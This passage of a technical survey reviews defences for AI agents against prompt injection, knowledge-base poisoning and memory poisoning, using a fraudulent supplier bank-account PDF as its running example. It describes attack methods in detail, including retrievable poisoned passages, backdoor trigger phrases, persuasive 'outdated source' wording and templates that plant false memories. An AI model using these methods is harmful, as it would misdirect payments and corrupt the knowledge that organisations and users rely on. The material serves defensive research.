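CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter about when planning happens, because the planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The planner receives only this request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, asks a quarantined model to extract the address and sends the reminder. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

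An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the plan already exists, but it could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison proposed the split between a planner and a quarantined model in 2023, and he credits the CaMeL team with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL addresses the flaw by tagging every value with its sources and permitted readers, and applying those tags to anything derived from the value. In the example, the address came from an email, so a policy can require the user's approval before the interpreter sends anything there.

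This kind of rule can also catch the false account number that the filters could not, because it doesn't depend on what the PDF contains. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the company's own supplier register, any number taken from the PDF is rejected. This includes genuine numbers, so somebody has to confirm every time a supplier really does change banks.

The policy has to cover the account number as well as the decision to pay. FIDES can enforce such a rule, but the policies Costa and colleagues used in their tests did not check tool-call arguments. Under those policies, an employee's trusted request to pay an invoice could still send money to an untrusted account number held in a variable.

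### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. Hiding untrusted values in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and did not count them as successes because the policy had blocked the action, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text.

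The labels helped produce this result. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the suite targets it. No attack could then arrive in a field labelled trusted. The test shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed these percentages of the tasks:

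| Task suite | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The basic agent without checks completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four suites, and FIDES completed 50%. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models may lose less than the table suggests.

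*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. These results may understate what CaMeL can do, because a competitor ran it through an adapter. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed on the banking suite. Their own agent, RANDORI, completed about as many tasks with its checks always on as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, though this result covers only the banking suite.

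Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to the usual comparison because benchmarks don't penalize agents for interrupting a person. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before taking any consequential action. When the team counted only tasks completed without human help, a basic agent using o3-mini that asked before every consequential action completed 24%, and FIDES completed 50%. By this measure, labels let the agent do more on its own, because it needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

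### Nine trusted notes and one untrusted note

Suppose an agent summarises ten notes about a supplier. Employees typed nine of them, which the company labels trusted, and the tenth comes from an email. The label of the summary is

T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

where T is trusted, U is untrusted, and ⊔, called the join, picks the more restrictive of two labels. The summary is untrusted although 90% of its sources are trusted. A majority vote would be unsafe because the software can't tell how the model used each note. The email might have supplied the only sentence that matters, such as the account number, or an instruction that changed how the model read the other nine.

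Suppose the agent takes ten notes every working day and summarises them. It merges the five daily summaries at the end of each week and the weekly summaries after four weeks. A summary is trusted only if every note behind it is trusted. If a random share *p* of the notes is untrusted, the chance that a summary of *n* notes is trusted is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Period covered | Notes behind the summary | Chance of being trusted if 1% of notes are untrusted | Chance if 10% are untrusted |
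|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| One week | 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Four weeks | 200 | 13% | less than one in a billion |

In practice, untrusted notes would probably arrive in clusters, which would leave more of the daily summaries clean. An agent that keeps a single running summary does worse because each version is built from the previous one. One untrusted note therefore makes every later version untrusted, even after the note's content has disappeared from the text.

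*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as the well-known problem of label explosion, in which all data ends up carrying every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The purchasing agent would have to ask for approval of every payment that relied on its memory, and its operator would be tempted to switch the checks off.

### What it costs to make data trusted again

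*SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, keeps each label until an explicit rule removes it. A model's written explanation can't remove a label, because an attacker could write an email that persuades the model to call the message safe. Costa and colleagues mention a looser option, relabeling a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, but warn against it because it weakens the guarantee. An attacker who got past the classifier would also get a trusted label for the document.

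A person can endorse the data instead. PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES that Kolluri and colleagues built, can show its user an untrusted item and let them decide whether to treat it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. PRUDENTIA also gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 human decisions across all of AgentDojo, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without human help.

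Endorsement makes each of the user's decisions matter more. If the user overlooks an eleventh task that an attacker has hidden in the email, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that users catch such attacks, so their finding that no attack succeeded depends partly on attentive users. They acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading, and leave the design of better prompts to future work. Endorsing a single value after checking it is safer. An employee who has confirmed an account number with the supplier by phone can mark that number as trusted and leave the rest of the PDF untrusted.

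FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's output to a simple type of data. For example, it can limit the model to answering yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer, but an attacker can still make the answer wrong. A simple type doesn't always limit the damage, because a ten-digit account number is too short to hold an instruction but can still direct a payment to the attacker. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the tests don't measure how much it helps.

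*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, and a quarantined model answers simple questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. An attacker can manipulate these answers to choose which branch the agent follows. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can get the agent to click on it without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. With this isolation, the average plan was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

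Keeping sources apart avoids the problem without asking anyone. The agent can summarize the nine trusted notes and the email separately, so that only the email's summary is untrusted. This needs more calls to the model, more storage and a label for each piece. The trusted summary also can't take account of the email, even if the email reports a delay that changes what the notes imply. The agent could still produce a combined summary for a person to read, as long as the payment tool doesn't rely on it.

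On some tasks, separation barely hinders the agent. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while attackers hide instructions in posts. The agents had to post a comment or upvote a post, so they could choose each action without reading the untrusted text. No attack succeeded, no human had to intervene, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as the basic agents with every model tested. Paying a supplier whose bank details have just changed is harder, because the agent can't make the payment without using the new details, which are untrusted.

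### Where labels get lost

A label that records where data came from can easily be lost or forged if it is written in the text itself. A note might begin "from an unverified email", and the next summary might leave those words out. An attacker can also write "verified by the finance department" in a PDF, and a model may copy this into its notes. FIDES stores labels in a separate metadata field, which its own software updates, so the model can paraphrase the text without affecting the label.

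The software must then track the data everywhere it goes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a failure in a group of agents that each run CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a web agent for the full text of two websites. The coordinating agent then pasted the text into a task for a third agent to send on Slack. CaMeL treats an agent's task as trusted, so the third agent's planner, which should never see web content, received it as part of its instructions. The paper calls this boundary laundering. To prevent it, the agents would have to exchange labels along with the text.

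Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL itself. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when a step that changes the variable runs. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the step never runs and the variable stays public, even though it reveals that the balance is not low. A later step could email that fact to an outsider. An attacker would first have to get such a program past the trusted planner, which limits the practical danger. RANDORI runs on an interpreter whose security guarantees Garby and colleagues proved and checked by machine. CaMeL also evaluates its policies only when a tool is called, so *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a step that verifies the plan before it runs.

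If source labels weren't kept with the data, software can try to reconstruct them afterwards. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), compares wording and meaning to work out whether content from a given source reached a sensitive action, even after a model has rewritten or summarised it. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of such flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its score combining these two measures was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. The NeuroTaint team built the test around the kinds of flow their system was designed to find, which probably favours it. Because it still missed some flows, it is better suited to investigation than to guaranteeing that no such flow occurred.

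Labels can also disappear in memory. If the purchasing agent's memory has no field for labels, the account number that was labelled untrusted in March has no label when the agent retrieves it in April, and the software has to apply a default. Garby and colleagues' programming language treats unlabelled data as trusted, which works as long as every outside source attaches its labels. If the memory has already dropped them, that default would let the payment through. Treating unlabelled entries as untrusted would block the payment, but it would also block payments based on any other old entry whose source wasn't recorded.

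## Poisoned documents in a shared knowledge base

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturing firm saves the supplier's PDF in a shared folder, and the software indexes the folder into the company's knowledge base overnight. The document has no effect until someone asks about the supplier, but any agent or chatbot that then looks up the supplier's bank details can retrieve the false account number.

### What a poisoned document has to do

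In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for such an attack, in which the attacker picks a target question and a false answer. The search must retrieve the poisoned text for that question, and the text must lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question would be very easy to retrieve but wouldn't contain an answer.

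PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. The attacker asks GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, then checks that a model shown only this passage gives that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again, and two or three tries are usually enough. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker puts the target question in front of it. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever, the model that computes the embeddings, can instead tune the opening words to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's, but this tuning made little difference to the results.

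Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts for each of 100 target questions per dataset. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, which uses a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. It did so for 99% of the questions with a store of 5.2 million texts and 91% with one of 8.8 million. A large store gives little protection because a poisoned text only has to match the question more closely than the few best genuine passages.

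Zou and colleagues also tested attacks that met only one condition. On Natural Questions, the system always retrieved texts that only repeated the question, but it gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. False passages without the question in front succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 100% of the time on HotpotQA, the store of 5.2 million texts. The supplier's PDF would probably meet both conditions without special wording, since it names the supplier and states an account number.

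### One poisoned passage among ten

The system in these tests retrieved five passages per question, so five poisoned texts could fill the context. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that this setup doesn't test whether a system can weigh conflicting evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the poisoned text states that many sources give the correct answer, but calls them outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. Korn cites success rates of 95% and 97% for the attack's two versions on Natural Questions. A letter saying that a supplier has closed its old account also presents earlier information as outdated, whether or not the letter is genuine.

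Korn ran the more fluent version of CorruptRAG against four systems built on GPT-5-mini. He used 921 questions for which the search found a passage with the correct answer, and for each question he added one poisoned text to the store. Of the questions each system answered correctly without the attack, CorruptRAG succeeded on 82% against ordinary RAG and 24% against a recursive language model, which writes code to examine a large set of documents piece by piece. The recursive model also read far more than ten passages on each topic, which may explain part of its advantage.

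In another system, MADAM-RAG, a separate model reads each passage, and the models then debate the answer. Korn's version, which differed from the original design, gave no answer to 41% of questions even without an attack. He also compared CorruptRAG with a plainly written false passage. In three of the four systems, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from its persuasive wording rather than from being easier to retrieve.

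The choice of model matters too. Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Claude resisted much better than others. But even a resistant model, like the filters, can't detect a false account number from the text alone.

### Triggers and knowledge graphs

An attacker who uses PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG has to guess what people will ask. *AgentPoison* (2024) instead plants a backdoor that responds to a short phrase, called a trigger. An automated search adjusts the trigger until queries containing it map to a small, separate region of the embedding space, where the poisoned entries also lie. Those queries then retrieve the poisoned entries, while ordinary queries map elsewhere. The attack requires no model training, and the trigger reads as coherent text. AgentPoison outperformed four other attacks on three agents, and it also works on an agent's own memory.

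Testing the knowledge base with ordinary questions is therefore unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker still has to get the trigger phrase into a query, but an agent may make this easy. If the agent writes its search queries from the text of incoming emails, the attacker can send an email containing the phrase.

Some systems search a graph instead of separate passages. An LLM extracts people, companies and other entities from the documents, along with the relations between them, and the system follows these links to find an answer. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang et al., 2025) found that existing poisoning attacks work less well on such systems. *KEPo* (2026) explains that the false claims form isolated clusters that rank low in searches. Its own attack connects the false claim to existing knowledge by forging a path through which that knowledge seems to have evolved into the claim.

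Graphs also make new attacks possible. Liang and colleagues designed an attack that falsifies a relation on which many answers depend, corrupting several answers at once, with a success rate of up to 98%. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes attacks that change a few words in the source documents so that the LLM builds a different graph. One forced chosen answers with a success rate above 93%. Another broke up the graph and cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text. Changing the source text requires edit access to existing documents, which in a company is often harder to get than permission to add new ones.

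### Weaknesses of the store itself

Often, far more people can write to a knowledge base than its owners realise. Zou and colleagues mention public edits to Wikipedia, websites that a company has copied into its knowledge base, and insiders. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Inside a company, anyone who can save a file in an indexed folder can write to the knowledge base, perhaps without knowing it. If a rule automatically saves email attachments to that folder, strangers can write to the knowledge base too.

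Documents can also leak between tenants, the separate customers or departments that share one store. Usually each passage is labeled with its tenant's name, and the software filters every search to return only that tenant's passages. If a programmer forgets the filter in one search function, one customer's question can retrieve another customer's contracts. Keeping a separate index for each tenant reduces this risk but costs more to run. Caches should also be separated by tenant, because otherwise an answer saved for one tenant could go to another who asks a similar question.

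Companies may also protect embeddings less carefully than documents because they look like meaningless numbers. Someone who steals embeddings and has access to the same embedding model can try to reconstruct the text. They can use a program that guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and repeatedly revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings can supply good first guesses. Short passages are easier to reconstruct because the same number of values describes fewer words. Deleting the original documents therefore doesn't make the embeddings safe to share.

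### Write permissions and review before indexing

To keep poisoned documents out of the shared store, a company can let only a few people add to it and hold everyone else's submissions for approval in an area that agents don't search. Updates to existing documents need the same treatment, since an attacker could otherwise submit a harmless file and change it after approval.

Checking a document like the supplier's PDF against the supplier register or by phone takes time, so the company has to choose which documents get a full check. If 2,000 documents arrive each day and 30 contain bank details, one employee could probably check those 30 and let most of the others through. Checking also delays genuine updates, because the agents keep quoting the old price list until someone approves the new one.

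Korn and Zou et al. both assume the attacker can already add documents, so their experiments don't measure how often permissions and review would stop an attack.

### Duplicate and anomaly checks

Five poisoned texts about one question tend to resemble each other, so software can look for copies before or after indexing, comparing hashes to find exact copies and embeddings to find near copies. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a check of this kind on PoisonedRAG's texts, using 40 questions from Natural Questions. It missed 68% of the poisoned texts and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones. When they deleted the target question from the front of each poisoned text, it missed 99%. The check takes less than half a millisecond per query, but it can't detect a poisoned document that has no copies, such as the supplier's PDF.

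Another check measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. It can catch strings of odd characters, but LLM-written poison usually reads like ordinary prose. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, a perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts but caught 94% of the poison they had generated from a template for a medical knowledge base, so a good result on one collection may not carry over to another.

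Putting the target question at the front of the poisoned texts has also made some filters look better than they are. An attacker can easily leave the question out, since the search still retrieved 93% of the texts after Kumar and Sahaym removed it. But removing it raised the miss rate from 19% to 76% for RAGuard, a filter based on similarity to the query and uneven predictability within a text. Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published tests of defences and confirmed that eight had used poisoned texts containing the target question. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the defence removed clean documents at the setting it would use in practice.

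### Access control at query time

The software should also check, for every search, whether the user may read each document, which requires the user's identity. If the agent searches through its own account, which can read everything, an intern could ask it about salaries and get an answer.

The timing of the permission check also matters. If the software retrieves the ten closest passages and then removes eight that the user isn't allowed to see, the model has only two to work with, even if the store holds many other relevant passages the user may read. Applying the permissions during the search avoids this, but the index must then hold an up-to-date copy of everyone's permissions. If an employee loses access to a folder in the morning and the index updates at midnight, the agent can reveal the folder's contents to that employee all day.

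Access control mainly protects secrets, but it also limits how many people a poisoned document can affect. A false document in one employee's private folder can affect only the answers that employee receives. Access control gives no protection against a false document in a folder that the whole company can read, which is where an attacker would want to put it.

### Clustering and contradiction checks

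TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checks the retrieved passages in two stages. It first splits them into two groups by embedding similarity and looks for a suspiciously tight group, since poisoned texts written for the same question tend to be close together. It then measures how many words the passages in that group share. If they share few, TrustRAG keeps the group, because it may consist of one poisoned passage and several clean ones.

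In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that are irrelevant or contradictory, and decides whether its own knowledge or the documents give the more reliable answer. Zhou and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Natural Questions:

| System | Attack success, one poisoned text | Attack success, five poisoned texts | Accuracy with no attack | Running time |
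|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 73% | 98% | 71% | 1× |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 6% | 65% | 1.4× |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 2% | 82% | 2.2× |

Clustering does little against a single poisoned text, so most of the protection then comes from comparing the retrieved texts with the model's own knowledge. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly without any documents. With five poisoned texts, TrustRAG answered 83% correctly, although nearly everything the search returned was false. Most of those correct answers presumably came from the model's training data. That data doesn't include a small supplier's account number, so TrustRAG would probably do much worse on a company's private records.

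Clustering can also remove clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code for this stage on ten passages per question. It removed at least 98% of PoisonedRAG's texts, whether or not they began with the target question, but also 12% of the clean passages. Their own version of the filter removed 67% of the clean passages from a store of financial documents. On medical documents, it removed all the poisoned texts and 1.4% of the clean passages. But the poisoned medical texts were much shorter than the genuine passages, and when they were padded to normal length with scrambled words, the filter missed 83% of them.

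Poisoned texts also don't have to resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues tried texts that varied in meaning, logic and style. At most 9% of these attacks succeeded against both stages with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) has since proposed a stronger attack that uses varied, distributed poisoned texts.

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out poisoned documents without discarding useful ones. An LLM extracts the entities, purpose and relations from each document, and another LLM call compares the result with ten hand-picked documents known to be correct. The system removes a document at this stage only if both this comparison and a clustering filter flag it. Before answering, the model checks each remaining document against the question, the other documents and its own knowledge.

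With one poisoned text per question on HotpotQA, 4.5% of attacks on the Mistral model succeeded with SeCon-RAG, compared with 14.5% with TrustRAG. But with five poisoned texts and Llama, 11% succeeded against SeCon-RAG and 3% against TrustRAG. SeCon-RAG also took longer, at 1.06 minutes per batch on Natural Questions compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. Someone also has to choose the reference documents, and ten may not be enough for a store that covers contracts, prices and technical manuals. According to Kumar and Sahaym, SeCon-RAG's released code includes the target question in the poisoned texts, and Si and colleagues didn't report a false-alarm rate.

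### Detecting poison from the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (2024) detects poisoning from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The method relies on these showing different patterns when the model repeats a planted answer than when it answers from genuine documents. A detector learns the difference from examples of both. Kumar and Sahaym list RevPRAG among the few defences tested with a stated false-alarm rate, on 1,500 questions per dataset, but they couldn't determine whether its poisoned text contained the target question.

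This method needs access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't have when they use a model through a commercial API. A company that runs its own model must collect examples of poisoned and clean answers, and probably has to retrain the detector whenever it changes the model. The detector flags the answer as a whole, so someone still has to find the responsible passage, perhaps with a forensic tool such as RAGForensics.

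### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits the influence of any single retrieved passage. The model answers the question separately from each passage, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. For short free-text answers, it counts the keywords across the responses, keeps those that appear often enough and prompts the model to answer from these alone. Each response can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. For longer texts, the software can instead combine the model's next-word predictions from the separate passages.

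A simplified vote shows what RobustRAG can guarantee. Of ten passages, seven support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and two support neither. The attacker replaces some of the seven with passages that support the wrong answer:

| Passages replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right answer wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right answer wins |
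| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie, so no guarantee |

Each replacement moves one vote from the right answer to the wrong one, so the lead after *r* replacements is 6 − 2*r*. The right answer still wins after any two replacements, whatever the attacker writes in them. No filter has to recognise the attack, and knowing how the defence works doesn't help the attacker. However, the guarantee covers only the vote count, so if most of the genuine passages are wrong, the vote will return a wrong answer.

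Xiang and colleagues mainly consider attackers who add passages, each of which pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top ten. Under their rule, an answer is safe if its lead among the remaining passages is larger than the number of passages added. Suppose two added passages push out two that support the right answer, leaving a vote of 5 to 1. The lead is four, so the answer is safe. If three added passages push out three that support it, the vote is 4 to 1, and a lead of three isn't enough.

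In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the system retrieved ten passages per question, and the attacker controlled one of them. On a set of short-answer questions about recent news, Mistral 7B with keyword counting answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Accuracy under two real attacks was much higher, at 72%, because these attacks were weaker than the worst case the proof covers. Across the question-answering tests, the attacks succeeded against RobustRAG at most 15% of the time.

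RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in these tests. Zhou and colleagues found that the keyword version, which made 11 model calls per question, took about 12 times as long. The difference between the two results may depend on whether the calls run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues also found a larger loss of accuracy. Without an attack, GPT-4o answered 76% of Natural Questions correctly with ordinary RAG but only 45% with RobustRAG.

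### When the attacker fills the retrieved set

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes a limit on how many passages the attacker controls, but RobustRAG can't enforce that limit. An attacker who controls eight of the ten passages can outvote the other two. Xiang and colleagues found that the share of answers they could guarantee fell to zero when five of ten passages were corrupt. In Zhou and colleagues' test with Llama, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 27% of the time with one poisoned text and 83% with five.

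Xiang and colleagues consider their limit reasonable for web search, where an attacker would have to push several malicious sites to the top of the results. The limit may be much easier to exceed in a company's knowledge base. The software splits documents into passages, so one 20-page PDF that keeps repeating the false account number could fill the retrieved set by itself.

A partial remedy is to count one vote per source instead of one per passage. The PDF would then get one vote however long it was. This requires a reliable record of where each passage came from, and an identity system that stops one person from posing as ten. Even without an attacker, ten reports that repeat one mistaken email would still get ten votes.

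### When only one document holds the answer

Many company facts appear in only one document. If one of ten retrieved passages gives a supplier's account number and the other nine don't mention it, the correct answer wins the vote 1 to 0. A single poisoned passage with a different number would tie the vote, so voting can't guarantee the correct answer against even one malicious document. Retrieving more passages wouldn't help, because they wouldn't mention the number either.

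Questions that require combining several documents are also difficult. If one document names an order's supplier and another gives that supplier's payment terms, neither alone is enough to answer a question about the order's payment terms. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler parts. Their software can also give the model several passages at a time. With groups of three, one version became as accurate as normal RAG on ordinary questions. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one poisoned passage corrupts its whole group, so the guarantee covers fewer questions.

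Voting also favours old information. If the supplier really does change banks, nine old invoices may show the previous account and one letter the new one. An agent that follows the majority would keep paying the old account. It would reject a fraudulent letter for the same reason, so the vote does not distinguish a genuine change from a fraudulent one. Giving newer documents more weight would let the genuine change through, but an attacker can put any date on a letter. Bank details therefore belong in the supplier register, and the knowledge base is better suited to questions where a wrong answer does less harm.

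## How untrusted content gets written into an agent's memory

A person or an indexing rule usually decides which documents enter a knowledge base, but the agent or the software around it decides what to keep in long-term memory, often without asking anyone. When the purchasing agent read the supplier's PDF in March, no employee chose to record the false account number. Published success rates for getting hostile content into memory range from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack, the model and the agent's design.

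### Four write channels

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* sorts memory writes into four channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content. The account number in the PDF could have entered the agent's memory through any of them.

The simplest way to get untrusted content into an agent's memory is an explicit instruction. Users can tell an agent to remember something, and an attacker can imitate such a request with a line in a PDF. If the agent obeys, the attacker controls the exact wording of the saved entry.

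Other writes follow a standing policy in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. The policy is often to save anything relevant or important, so the PDF doesn't need to contain a command. The agent records new bank details for a regular supplier because they look relevant.

Compaction is the third channel, since the summary may go into long-term memory. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places and in different words, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker can also pad the document so that the window fills up while the claim is still in it. (Compaction can also drop safety rules without any attacker, which is a separate problem.)

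Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a skill, a saved procedure that they follow when a similar task comes up. If the agent updated a supplier's bank details from a letter, the skill might include that step for every supplier. Agents that revise their own skills can make this worse because they treat each run without an error as evidence that the procedure works, and later steps may come to depend on the bad one.

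A control on one channel leaves the others open. For example, software that blocks commands to remember things would not stop the agent from saving the account number under its standing policy.

### Write success on two agents

That paper's benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The tasks include handling email, browsing the web and running scripts. Each attack case hides one hostile text in material the agent processes. After the session, an LLM judge searches the agent's memory for the attacker's entry or a paraphrase of it. In a second session, the agent receives a related question, and a judge checks whether the response follows the planted entry.

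The paper's "attack success rate" (ASR) is the result of the first check. It measures only how often attacks get content written into memory, so an ASR of 67% doesn't mean that 67% of the attacks did any harm.

The tests covered two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. OpenClaw can't create skills from experience, so its average covers five kinds of attack instead of six.

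| Attack | Channel | Write success, OpenClaw | Write success, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Claim repeated in several places | Compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| False fact with no command | Standing policy | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Fake record of a past task | Standing policy | 31.67% | 73.33% |
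| Bad step in a task that becomes a skill | Skill creation | not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 66.67% |

Hermes is easier to poison because its standing policy saves more and it starts compacting memory at only 2,200 characters. The difference is largest for false facts such as the account number.

The paper concludes that attacks with explicit markers work better on OpenClaw than disguised ones, but the individual results are more mixed. Fake records of past tasks succeeded more often than plain commands. Commands that waited for the user to say "yes" succeeded much more often than either, possibly because the agent then wrote to memory after a message the user had actually typed.

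In the second session, the stored entries influenced 64.70% of responses on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the write success rate by the influence rate for each kind of attack, then averaging, gives about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The two agents therefore differ much more in expected harm than in write success.

These rates may not carry over to other models. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark also placed the hostile text beside the user's request, in a block labelled as external data, instead of delivering it through a tool. It told the agent to treat that block as untrusted, and an agent without that warning might store more of the hostile text.

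### Filters tested on memory attacks

MPBench also tested four filters designed to catch prompt injections. It classified the attacks that use commands or repeated claims as having explicit markers. The other attacks are disguised as ordinary facts, task records or procedures.

| Filter | Caught, explicit markers | Caught, posing as ordinary content | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
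| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor did best, with Llama 3.1 70B as its guard model. The same model wrote the test cases, which may have made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

Adapting the filters to memory attacks produced mixed results. After retraining, PIGuard caught 46.66% of the disguised attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose to 5.33%. PromptArmor got slightly worse. CommandSans's overall detection rate rose from 52% to 61% and its false-alarm rate fell from 45% to 9%, so the paper's conclusion that detection didn't meaningfully improve seems too negative for that filter. Even so, no adapted filter caught half of the disguised attacks.

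*When Agents Remember Too Much* presents GhostWriter, an attack that uses emails and calendar invitations to plant false information, such as a claim that a colleague has a new address, in an agent's memory. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of the attacks reached memory. Tone alone can determine whether a filter detects these attacks. A version of PromptArmor that used ChatGPT caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite statements. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

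### One template for many documents

MPBench used fixed templates to generate its attack texts, without tuning them against the agents. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) instead searched for one reusable template that could plant any chosen memory through almost any document. An LLM proposed templates to test on sample documents, and a second LLM explained why some failed. The search used these explanations to improve the templates.

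The test used 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change the assistant's beliefs about the user or its behaviour in conversation, for instance by making it remember that the user prefers a certain brand. In the other 200, the goal was to make the assistant take an action, such as uploading exported files to an address the attacker controls. In one setup, the assistant saved memories itself with a memory tool, and in the other, a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided what to save.

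| Model | Behaviour goals, memory tool | Behaviour goals, separate manager | Action goals, memory tool | Action goals, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
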